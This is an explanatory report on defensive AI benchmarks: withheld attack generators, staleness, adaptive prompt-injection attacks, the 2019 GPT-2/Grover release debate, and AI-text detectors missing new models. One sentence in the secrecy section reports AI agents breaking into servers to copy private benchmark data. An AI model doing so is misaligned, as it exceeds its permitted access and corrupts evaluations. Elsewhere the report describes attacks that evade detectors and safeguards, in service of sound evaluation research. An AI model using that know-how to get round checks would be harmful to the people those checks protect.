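# Do withheld attack generators make defensive AI benchmarks stale or misleading?

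## How a benchmark can publish its test and keep back its attacks

A defensive benchmark is a standard test of how well a detector or safeguard handles attacks. The detector might be a filter for phishing emails or a program that tells machine-written essays from human ones. The safeguard might be the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a crime. Researchers use these tests to compare methods, and companies quote the results when they release a product.

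Most defensive benchmarks have four parts. The first two are genuine items, such as ordinary emails, which the detector should leave alone, and attack samples, which it should catch. The third is an attack generator, the model, code, prompts or procedure that produced the attack samples. In some cases, the generator is a crowd of people trying to break a system. The fourth is a scoring rule that turns the detector's answers into a number.

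Many benchmark makers publish the test, or at least its scores, but withhold the attack generator. The worry is that attackers' tools improve while the test stays the same, and that without the generator, outsiders can't update the test or check how outdated it is. The test's age and the generator's secrecy could each cause problems, and it is easy to blame one for the effects of the other.

### Keeping score

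A detector usually gives each item a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two genuine items score 0.5 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

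The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate again requires a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that the detector wrongly flags. With 1,000 genuine emails and a limit of 1%, the operator raises the threshold until only 10 of them trigger an alarm. If 620 of 1,000 phishing emails still trigger an alarm at that threshold, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is 62%.

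A safeguard inside a chatbot may not produce a suspicion score, so evaluators instead report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For example, 30 successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 15%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers calculate this rate differently. Some count a goal as achieved if any one of many tries succeeds, while others allow only one try. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The paper takes the number 392 from a published comparison in which the competing method got one try per prompt.

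### Four release arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to publish everything. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) came from a contest in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. The organisers released the contest platform, the code, details of the defences and all the attacks they collected. *INFUSE* (2026) tests the same kind of attack using examples written by hand, and its code, test harness and labelled records are available under open licences.

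The second arrangement is to publish the samples but withhold the generator. In the third, the evaluator keeps a sealed test set, runs submitted detectors on it and reports only the scores. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 4,700 attacks on AI agents that the organisers meant to keep as a private leaderboard and renew through later competitions. The fourth is managed access, in which restricted material goes only to applicants who have passed a check of their identity and purpose. *FragBench* (2026), a set of attacks split into innocent-looking fragments, comes close to managed access because its dataset and generator are public but access to its most sensitive components is restricted.

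Real releases often mix the four. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers published the evaluation kit without the attack strings. They also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a family of models with downloadable weights, but had failed on every closed model. Anyone may ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark. Each participating AI company gets the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, get all the attacks.

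Benchmarks already withhold their attack generators. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, tests whether detectors can tell human code from machine code, using about two million samples from 77 language models. One class is adversarial code, which a model wrote to pass for human. *AICD Bench* releases the samples but not the adversarial prompts, because people could use the prompts to evade detectors. The benchmark extends an older collection, however, and *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) explains in general terms how the adversarial samples in that collection were made. About half came from prompts that told a model to "write like a human" in various ways. The other half came from models tuned on 157,000 pairs of human and machine answers to prefer the human one. Those pairs are public, so a patient outsider could rebuild roughly half the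 generator.

The second example is stricter. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested AI agents on attacking and repairing software in five nonpublic environments, some with real flaws that the vendors had not yet patched. They withhold the private target programs, the exploit instructions, the patches and the raw trajectories (step-by-step logs of what each agent did). Their tables also omit the names of the flaw types. They release anonymised outcomes and analysis scripts, so a reader can recompute every number but must apply for controlled access to rerun any attack.

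### Two reasons for secrecy

Heldt and colleagues give both of the usual reasons for withholding attacks. One is misuse, since people could use a working exploit to attack a program that hasn't been patched. The other is overfitting, where a system scores well because it was trained or tuned on the benchmark's own samples or close copies. Published tasks and solutions end up in the training data of later models, which can then recall an answer instead of working it out. AICD Bench withholds its prompts because of possible misuse, and plans a private portion with hidden labels because of possible overfitting. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps its attack code and settings as internal records, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

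Benchmark developers who are worried about misuse can often publish attack samples that are harmless on their own and withhold only the generator. If they are worried about overfitting, they have to withhold both, because anyone with the generator can produce thousands of close copies of the samples.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on "longevity", roughly how well a test resists losing its value over time. AILuminate, a safety benchmark with a confidential test set, scored 75, and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and the public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. These results arguably don't prove that secrecy works, because the scores come from expert judgement and award points for secrecy directly. The team also compared longevity with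 how fast models had caught up with seven of the tests, but found the sample far too small for conclusions. Private test data can also leak. Heldt and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, looking for benchmark solutions, broke into servers and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

### Stale and misleading

A benchmark is stale when its attacks no longer resemble those in current use, and misleading when its score gives users a false belief about protection. Benchmarks often have both problems, but can have either one alone.

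AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests, look stale. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tried both and set them aside because models with no added defence already refused almost everything. Attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time on AdvBench and 2.2% on JailbreakBench, which left a defence little to improve. The models may have become more careful in general, or they may have trained on these very prompts; the figures do not show which. Either way, making the sets public did not keep them fresh. A stale test need not mislead anyone if its scores are labelled with what they measure, such as "against the attacks of 2023".

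A new test can mislead even when its attacks are up to date. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a detector that reached a seemingly good AUC of 0.879, then calculated how it would perform if attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions. Out of 1,000 sessions, 20 would be hijacked, and the detector would raise about 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be right. An analyst would get about twelve false alarms for each real one. The test sets in this field contain between 16% and 86% attacks, so a security team can learn little from those scores about how a detector would perform on its own traffic.

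### Taking the gap apart

The gap between a benchmark score and real protection has several causes, which an example with invented numbers helps to separate. In this example, a detector has a fixed threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate.

- On the benchmark's published samples it catches 95% of attacks.
- On fresh samples from the same generator it catches 91%.
- On the attacks now in use it catches 74%.
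- When an attacker has this particular detector to practise on, and tunes each attack until it gets through, it catches 40%.

The whole gap is 55 points:

95 − 40 = (95 − 91) + (91 − 74) + (74 − 40) = 4 + 17 + 34

The 4 points are due to overfitting or luck. Only the samples changed, so the detector may have gained those points from familiarity with the old ones, but with only 200 attacks in each set, chance alone could easily produce a difference that size. The 17 points are due to drift. Part of this may be concept drift in the strict sense, a change over time in the data the detector receives. Part may have been there from the start, because the generator never resembled real attackers very closely. The 34 points are due to adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the defence under test. A static test cannot measure their effect, because its attacks are fixed in advance.

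The best measure of protection among the four numbers depends on the attacker. For a shop facing criminals who send everyone the same message, it is the 74%, and for a bank with a patient enemy, it is the 40%.

This arithmetic has a precedent in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks by following the original recipes as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the fall into an "adaptivity gap", a "distribution gap" and random sampling error. Their adaptivity gap refers to models overfitting to a test, not to attackers adapting. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best models lost least, which is the opposite of what years of tuning to the test should produce. The team concluded that their new images were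 slightly harder. If a careful team with good documentation could not quite reproduce a recipe for collecting photographs, an outsider who guesses at a secret recipe for attacks will do worse.

Later studies have measured each step in the split separately, but on different systems, so their results should not be added together. In *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), Haimes, Wenner and colleagues measured overfitting by writing new questions for part of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. They accepted the new set only after four statistical checks failed to distinguish it from the old one. One check was that models from before TruthfulQA's release had to do equally well on both sets. They then tested 20 newer models, some of which scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones.

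A mismatch that exists from the start can be larger. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on a pool of 18 datasets. In the usual test, where training and test items come from the same datasets, one detector had an AUC of 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The detectors had largely learned surface features of particular datasets. Fomin distinguishes this from adaptive attack, since the held-out attacks were different but not designed to beat the detectors.

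A withheld generator makes this kind of mismatch harder to see. Abbasi and colleagues studied AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic records of AI agents at work, whose makers released the records but not the prompts and scripts used to generate them. Detectors trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on records from another benchmark, AgentDojo, which is about what guessing would score. This was partly because the generator had left patterns in the records that separated harmless from attacked ones. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training records and under 5% of the attacked ones, so a detector could do well on AgentDrift by looking for it. The team found this flaw from the records alone, so it was discoverable without the generator, but they still ask benchmark makers to release generation prompts and scripts. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, their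 labels and how their attacks were built, so the study cannot attribute the detectors' failure to any one cause.

### What an outsider can measure

Which of these steps an outsider can check depends on what the benchmark's makers release. The table uses the invented numbers and assumes that the outsider can run the detector.

| Arrangement | Overfitting (95 to 91) | Drift (91 to 74) | Adaptation (74 to 40) |
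|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Yes, by running the generator again | Yes, with a collection of current attacks | Yes, by attacking the detector |
| Samples public, generator withheld | Only by rebuilding the generator | Only mixed with overfitting (95 to 74) | Yes, by attacking the detector |
| Sealed test set | No, unless the evaluator also publishes samples and reports both scores | Roughly, with a collection of current attacks | Yes, by attacking the detector |
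| Managed access | Approved applicants only | Approved applicants; others as the arrangement for the public part allows | Yes, by attacking the detector |

The sealed set works better than one might expect. If developers have never seen the samples, the reported score should already be near 91%, and an outsider who gathers current attacks can measure the drift almost directly. This holds only while the evaluator limits submissions. McGregor and colleagues list unlimited runs as a failure in its own right, since a developer can tune to a hidden test by trying repeatedly.

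The last column barely changes from row to row, because adaptation depends only on the attacker and the detector. To adapt, an attacker needs access to the detector and a lot of effort.

Now suppose that the makers of the invented benchmark publish their old generator after three years. An outsider uses it to produce new samples and gets a score of 91% on them, compared with 95% on the benchmark. The difference measures the overfitting. It doesn't measure the 17 points of drift, because the old generator still produces the attacks of three years ago. Measuring the drift requires collecting the attacks in use now. An open generator also lets people substitute a newer language model, but that makes a new generator, and only a comparison with real attacks can show whether its output is any closer to them.

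Waiting to release an attack generator is risky, because a generator that depends on a company's model can become unavailable without anyone deciding to withhold it. TruthfulQA filtered some of its questions through a version of GPT-3 and kept only those the model got wrong. When Haimes and colleagues wanted to recreate that part of the test, the model was no longer available, so they had to leave that part out.

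### Generators that search

The generators discussed so far only produce samples. In AICD Bench, for example, the prompts and tuned models produce human-looking code without using the detector that will later be tested on it. Other generators take a particular defence as input and search for attacks that beat it. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that starts from known prompt injections and revises them against each defence. The crowd in a red-teaming contest, where people compete to break a system, is also a searching generator.

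Evaluators lose more when a benchmark withholds a generator that searches than when it withholds one that samples. They can learn most of what there is to know about a sampling generator from ten thousand published samples, so they mainly lose the check on overfitting. A search generator's published attacks are ones it found against old defences. Replaying them against a new defence is a static test, and the evaluator no longer has the tool that would have measured the 34 points. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between direct attacks, built on the system under test, and transfer attacks, built on another system and reused on the one under test.

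A defence that does better in static tests can do worse against attackers trained to break it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training models to resist prompt injection, ACT and BCT. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better in the static tests. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each defended version, and the attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. A buyer with only the static scores would have picked BCT, the weaker defence against trained attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

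An evaluator who cannot borrow a search tool has to build one and pay to run it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 cases because running every attack on every case was "prohibitively expensive". Contests also cost money. The one Dziemian and colleagues describe ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and its organisers promised quarterly updates because, they said, static benchmarks go out of date quickly. They seem to have kept that promise, since *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, in the first quarter of 2026, and in April, June, July and August.

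Even with the search tool, a tester may underestimate what an attacker can do. *AutoDojo* sometimes reports a lower success rate for its search than for the plain fixed attack, mostly where the defence is weak and a blunt command works better than a subtle one. Where the defence is strong, a longer search might still succeed. The 40% in the invented example is therefore an upper limit on the detector's performance against an adaptive attacker, and someone with a bigger budget may push it lower.

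## GPT-2 and Grover: the 2019 dispute over releasing a text generator

An early case of a company publishing attack samples while withholding the generator began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening with a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and phishing messages, so it withheld the full model's weights, the 1.5 billion learned numbers (parameters) needed to run it, and released a version about a twelfth of the size. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, a post from the research group fast.ai, set out a case for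 releasing the model.

### Nine months of staged release

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time. That month it published the version with 355 million parameters and gave selected partners the two larger ones. OpenAI released the version with 774 million parameters with *GPT-2* (2019), a six-month follow-up dated 20 August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November, the day it came out.

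The May release also included data for detection research. For each of the four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI published 250,000 samples from each of two sampling methods for training detectors, with smaller sets for validation and testing. It added 250,000 human-written documents from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2. The data was in effect a defensive benchmark, and OpenAI released it about six months before the full model.

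Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, argued for releasing strong generators. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article from a headline, a date and the name of an outlet. The largest version, Grover-Mega, matched the full GPT-2 in size and architecture. Human raters trusted its rewrites of articles from propaganda sites more than the originals, by 2.42 to 2.19 on a three-point scale. The team nevertheless concluded that keeping generators private would leave "little recourse against adversarial attacks".

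GPT-2 and Grover had quite similar release policies in practice. The Grover team released its two smaller models in June 2019 and made researchers apply for Grover-Mega. More than 30 teams had received it by the time Rowan Zellers defended the policy in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He also called the vetting slow and the rules "completely unilateral" in that article. In September the team dropped the application form and let anyone download the model.

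### How well Grover detected Grover

The team trained Grover on news published between December 2016 and March 2019 and tested detection on articles from April 2019. They combined 10,000 articles generated by Grover with 10,000 real ones. Each detector trained on 5,000 of each kind, then classified 8,000 others as written by a human or a machine. The sets were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

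The best existing detectors reached 73% accuracy. They were language models with a final layer added to classify text, and included BERT, which Google built to analyse text, and the smaller versions of GPT-2. Grover-Mega, adapted in the same way, reached 92%. The team took the detector from a slightly earlier point in Grover-Mega's training than the generator, so the two were similar but not identical.

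Grover detectors were roughly 90% accurate against Grover generators of the same size. Accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger and rose above 98% when the detector was larger.

The comparison of 92% with 73% therefore overstates the value of having the attacker's own model, because Grover-Mega was also more than four times the size of any rival. Grover-Large, with 355 million parameters, is a fairer match for them. In the detailed results of the paper's final version, Grover-Mega scores 91.6% on Grover-Mega's articles, Grover-Large 79.5% and the best rival 70.1%. The gap splits as follows:

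91.6 − 70.1 = (91.6 − 79.5) + (79.5 − 70.1) = 12.1 + 9.4

So 12.1 points are associated with the detector's size and 9.4 with whether it is a Grover model. Some of the 9.4 points may come from Grover's training on news, since GPT-2 was trained on general web pages. But BERT also did worse than Grover, even after the team gave it extra training on news.

Zellers and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the family advantage. A generator that can choose any next word sometimes chooses an odd one, and its text becomes less like normal English as it gets longer. To prevent this, Grover chose only from the most likely words at each step, those that together made up, say, 96% of the probability. This leaves a trace, because Grover never uses a word outside that set and human writers sometimes do. If a human writer does so about once in 25 words, the chance that a 100-word human passage contains no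 such word is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. A detector can use this clue only if it ranks words much as the generator does, and another copy of the generator is best placed to do that.

The team also tested a defender with few samples. The attacker used Grover-Mega with a cutoff the defender didn't know. The defender had between 16 and 256 articles from Grover-Mega and added articles from a weaker Grover to reach 5,000. Accuracy was about 78% when the weaker model was Grover-Large, and about 50%, no better than guessing, when the defender had no substitute articles. As the share of articles from Grover-Mega grew, accuracy approached 92%. Grover-Large thus provided about two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, but it was an unusually good substitute because it had the same design and training data as the attacker's model.

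### What OpenAI's detectors found

Clark, Radford and Wu published two simple detectors alongside the GPT-2 samples. One looks only at how often words and pairs of words occur, so it needs no access to GPT-2 itself. Its accuracy depended on the size of the generator and on the sampling method:

| Size of GPT-2 | Any next word allowed | Only the 40 likeliest allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
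| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Restricting the model's choice of words made its text easier to detect, partly because it then used too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. An attacker who removed the restriction on the full model would have cut this detector's accuracy by 18 points, though readers might have found the text less convincing.

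The other detector uses a version of GPT-2 to calculate how probable a text is, then applies a threshold. It did worse than a detector that counts words. When each word was chosen from the 40 most likely, the full GPT-2 detected its own text 81.8% of the time, and the smallest GPT-2 detected the full model's text just as well. The full model was rather poor at detecting the smallest model's text. Text generated without the 40-word limit was less probable than human writing, and text generated with it was more probable, so a threshold designed for one method would label human and machine text the wrong way round for the other.

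These results seem to contradict Grover's because the two teams used their models differently. Grover's team trained its detectors further on labelled examples, while the GPT-2 detector only compared a probability with a threshold. The GPT-2 results show that having the generator is little help to a defender who uses it so crudely.

By November OpenAI had a much better detector, made by training RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from WebText. OpenAI reported a detection rate of about 95%. Results depended heavily on which sampling methods it used in training and testing, and training on a mixture of methods made the detector more reliable. Larger models' text was harder to detect, but training on it made detectors more accurate and robust.

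In August 2019, OpenAI called the Grover team's approach promising but not good enough, estimating that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99% on many kinds of generated text. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 1,000 of every million human-written articles as machine-generated. OpenAI also warned that attackers could change their sampling method, discard samples that a detector caught, or fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen text). When it released its own detector in November, it acknowledged that attackers could use the detector to practise evasion.

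Some evidence supported the warning about fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues tried their word-counting detector on a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, and detection fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. About half of the drop came from the reviews being shorter than web pages, and the remaining 11 points or so came from the change in the writing. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute, who study extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies and found that automated detectors performed poorly on the output.

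### Whether the published samples were enough

OpenAI's best detector was a RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2's output, and training it did not require GPT-2's weights. An outsider could have trained a similar detector on the samples published in May, months before the full model came out. Publishing the samples therefore gave defenders most of what they needed to recognise ordinary GPT-2 text. The result also weakens the claim that a good detector must share the generator's design, since RoBERTa, like BERT, processes text in both directions, while GPT-2 generates it from left to right.

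OpenAI's 95% and Grover's 92% are not directly comparable. OpenAI's detector worked on web pages and Grover's on news, the sampling differed, and OpenAI had up to 250,000 training samples, while Grover's detectors had 5,000. The larger training set may explain why a model related to BERT did so well in OpenAI's study when BERT itself had struggled in Grover's.

RoBERTa also gave OpenAI an option that the Grover team lacked, which was to publish a detector without releasing a strong generator. RoBERTa generates text poorly, so a detector built on it gives attackers something to practise against but no new way to produce text. A detector built on Grover could also help them generate disinformation. The project page, *Grover* (2019), acknowledges that strong detectors of disinformation "will also be strong disinformation generators".

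Access to the weights let researchers generate a wider variety of text than the published set, which covered only two sampling methods and one model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Without the weights, a defender who expected a different sampling method, or a GPT-2 fine-tuned on political news, could not produce examples from the full model. OpenAI recognised this need, since it gave the University of Texas at Austin access to study how well detectors handle fine-tuned models and transfer between language models. Other researchers could fine-tune only the smaller versions.

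Attackers benefit from the same variety, which is the best argument for having withheld the weights. How much withholding them helped depends on how many people could have made their own model. Grover-Mega cost about $35,000 to train, including data collection. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI* describes two graduate students at Brown University, with no background in language modelling, who replicated it that month. So withholding probably delayed casual misuse by some months and would not have stopped a determined organisation.

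OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak support for either side, because the full model had only just become public and covert propaganda is hard to observe. The lack of misuse could also mean either that the staged release worked or that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. Zellers leaned towards the second explanation in The Gradient, arguing that neither GPT-2 nor Grover wrote well enough or was easy enough to steer, and that a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour.

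### This generator, or one as good as the attacker's

The argument for release contains two claims that need separate evidence: that defenders need the same generator an attacker will use, and that they need a generator as good as the attacker's.

Grover's 9.4-point advantage over the best rival of similar size is the main support for the first claim. This advantage matters most when an attacker downloads a public model and uses it unchanged. But Zellers also reported that Grover labelled news written by GPT-2 as fake with 96% accuracy, without using GPT-2's weights or training on its output. However, GPT-2 was weaker than Grover at writing news, so the test did not show how well Grover would detect news from a stronger generator.

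The second claim has better support. Grover's detectors lost accuracy whenever the generator was larger than the detector, and OpenAI's detectors became more robust when trained on text from larger models. Yejin Choi, who led the Grover project, told GeekWire in June 2019 that researchers "have to be one step ahead of potential misuse", which is an argument for strong generators in general. But OpenAI's evidence concerns text from a strong model. A company can supply that text without releasing the model, if it publishes enough of it, covers the sampling methods and fine-tuned versions an attacker might choose, and publishes new samples for each new model.

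One of Zellers's own arguments makes the first claim harder to defend. He wrote that a serious attacker probably wouldn't use Grover's published weights and would instead train a significantly larger model. If so, releasing Grover adds little to the danger. But a defender who relies on Grover would then face a generator larger than the detector, and the team's experiments found accuracy below 81% in that situation.

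That position was already realistic in 2019. By August the chip company NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said it expected detection to become harder as models grew. The Grover team warned that its detector's performance "might degrade in practice". Neither group claimed to have a detector for the next generation of models. Microsoft's catalogue still lists detecting GPT-2 text as the RoBERTa detector's main purpose.

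Defenders could reuse the method by collecting samples from each new generator and retraining. The GPT-2 weights were of limited use for this. After November, anyone could use them to fill gaps in the May dataset by generating any number of samples, on any subject and with any sampling method. But those samples would all come from GPT-2, and a defender worried about an 8.3-billion-parameter model needed samples from that model or one like it.

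## AI-text detectors when new language models appear

In 2024, the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-2 detectors still caught 96.3% of GPT-2's text but only 33.8% of GPT-4's. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this for *RAID*, a large benchmark for detectors of machine-written text. The team published the texts, the prompts, and the code that ran the models and applied the attacks, so RAID is a good test of whether openness keeps a benchmark up to date.

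### An open benchmark with hidden labels

RAID starts from 14,971 human-written documents of eight kinds, including news articles, recipes, poems and scientific abstracts. The team put each document's title into a simple prompt, such as "Write a recipe for [title]", and gave it to 11 language models. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and six had downloadable weights. Each model wrote one version by always choosing the most likely next word and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Where a model allowed it, the team also made versions with a penalty for repeating words. This produced 509,014 machine texts.

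The team then altered every text, human and machine, with 11 attacks, such as misspellings, synonyms, paraphrase and invisible characters. With the unaltered original, that makes 12 versions of each text:

(509,014 + 14,971) × 12 = 6,287,820

The attacks assume someone who knows nothing about the detector and gets one attempt, so RAID is a static test.

The team withheld the labels for 10% of the dataset. Developers enter the leaderboard by running their detector on those texts and submitting its predictions for scoring. The leaderboard separates detectors whose developers say they trained on RAID from the rest. Withholding the labels makes it harder to train on the answers, although a cheat could probably identify many of the human texts by searching for them online. It doesn't help with drift, because that 10% uses the same 11 models as the rest of the dataset.

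Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. On text that hadn't been altered to evade detection, the commercial detector Originality.ai did best overall, catching 85.0%. Binoculars, a free detector that compares the probabilities two language models assign to a text, caught 79.6%. Binoculars detected 99.6% of ChatGPT's text but only 45.2% of the text from MPT, an open model without chat training. Adding a repetition penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing words, was enough alone to cut accuracy by up to 38 points.

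Detectors do much better when their developers can train them on text from the models in the test. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* describes a three-month contest on RAID in which all the models and subjects also appeared in the training data. Nine teams entered, and several exceeded 99% accuracy on machine text at the same 5% false positive rate. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found a similar contrast on two other collections. Their best detectors had an AUC of at least 0.994 on familiar data, but none was reliable when both the models and the subjects were new.

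Companies can use the RAID leaderboard to market their detectors and find faults in them. Penn Engineering reported that Originality.ai ranked its detector there soon after RAID came out and used the data to look for weaknesses. Researchers also use the dataset as a reference for their own tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a 2026 study of machine text on the web, ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on all of RAID while checking the error rates of an open detector. A high RAID score now shows that a detector can handle models released by 2023. That is useful for searching old web pages but gives little evidence of how well the detector would work on this year's student essays.

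### GPT-5.4 and a ten-week gap

Pangram matters because institutions act on its results. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used it to screen submissions to one track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested the AI-text detector Pangram on text from GPT-5.4 soon after OpenAI released the model on 5 March 2026. They had language models rewrite human-written abstracts from the preprint server arXiv while keeping the information. Pangram was near-perfect on older models but labelled only 34.0% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted.

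Pangram reported a very different figure at the time, detecting 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues could not explain the conflict, but suggested that their abstracts may have been shorter than Pangram's test documents, or that their prompts and subject matter may have differed from the detector's training data. The figures could both be right, since a detector can recognise a model's ordinary essays but miss its rewritten abstracts.

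On 13 May, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It released version 3.3 that day and claimed a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7. Five days later it released version 3.3.2, which fixed a bug, and Ren and colleagues found that this version detected GPT-5.4 much better.

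The update came 69 days after GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI kept the model's weights private but sold access to it, so Pangram could have collected samples from the start. Even with access to the generator, a detector company needs time to notice the failure, retrain its detector and check that the new version does not mislabel more human writing as AI-generated.

Ren and colleagues saw the same problem with their own detectors, which they trained on single sentences. A detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the sentences from gpt-oss-120b, and anyone can download both models.

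### Twenty-three models in order of release

A bad result on one new model could be an accident. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested 23 model versions released from June 2023 to August 2026. Fourteen came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta. The models rewrote 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT.

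The researchers trained a separate detector for each situation they studied. Every detector used RoBERTa, the model behind OpenAI's 2019 detector, and the same number of training examples. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human abstracts from 30,925 other PNAS papers.

A detector trained on the model version it had to recognise caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. In a more realistic test, the detector was trained only on the same company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, it caught at least 85.5%, with a median of 95.4%. But it caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model Meta released in August 2026.

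Detectors become outdated at uneven rates. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version. One trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, several releases later. Retraining once a year would be far too slow for the first detector and wasteful for the second.

Vocabulary seems to account for much of the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the distance between each pair of versions' word frequencies, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no shared words). Detectors transferred worse between versions that were further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.85 across 253 pairs. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the furthest from their nearest predecessors. Detector companies could use this distance as a warning sign, since measuring it takes only a sample of the new model's text, although the correlation doesn't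 prove that vocabulary causes the failures.

Keeping samples from every model does not fully solve the problem either. The study compared several ways of screening for all 23 versions at once:

| Screen | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, any of which can raise a flag | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| The same 23, with a stricter joint threshold | about 1% | about 17% |
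| One detector trained on a mix of all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

If the 23 detectors' errors were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, of human abstracts. Some of their errors overlap, so they flag 11.9%, still far too high for a journal. The single detector was trained on only about 138 Muse-Glimmer rewrites, but training it on all the available examples did not help, and it then missed 37.9%.

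Pangram 3.3.2 came out about three months before Muse-Glimmer, so its 79.8% miss rate is another example of a detector tested on a model newer than itself. Its miss rate also varied across the other model versions. It missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, and the study found no significant relationship between a version's release date and how often Pangram missed its rewrites. These figures count a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human, which is the scoring method most favorable to Pangram.

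### After the updates

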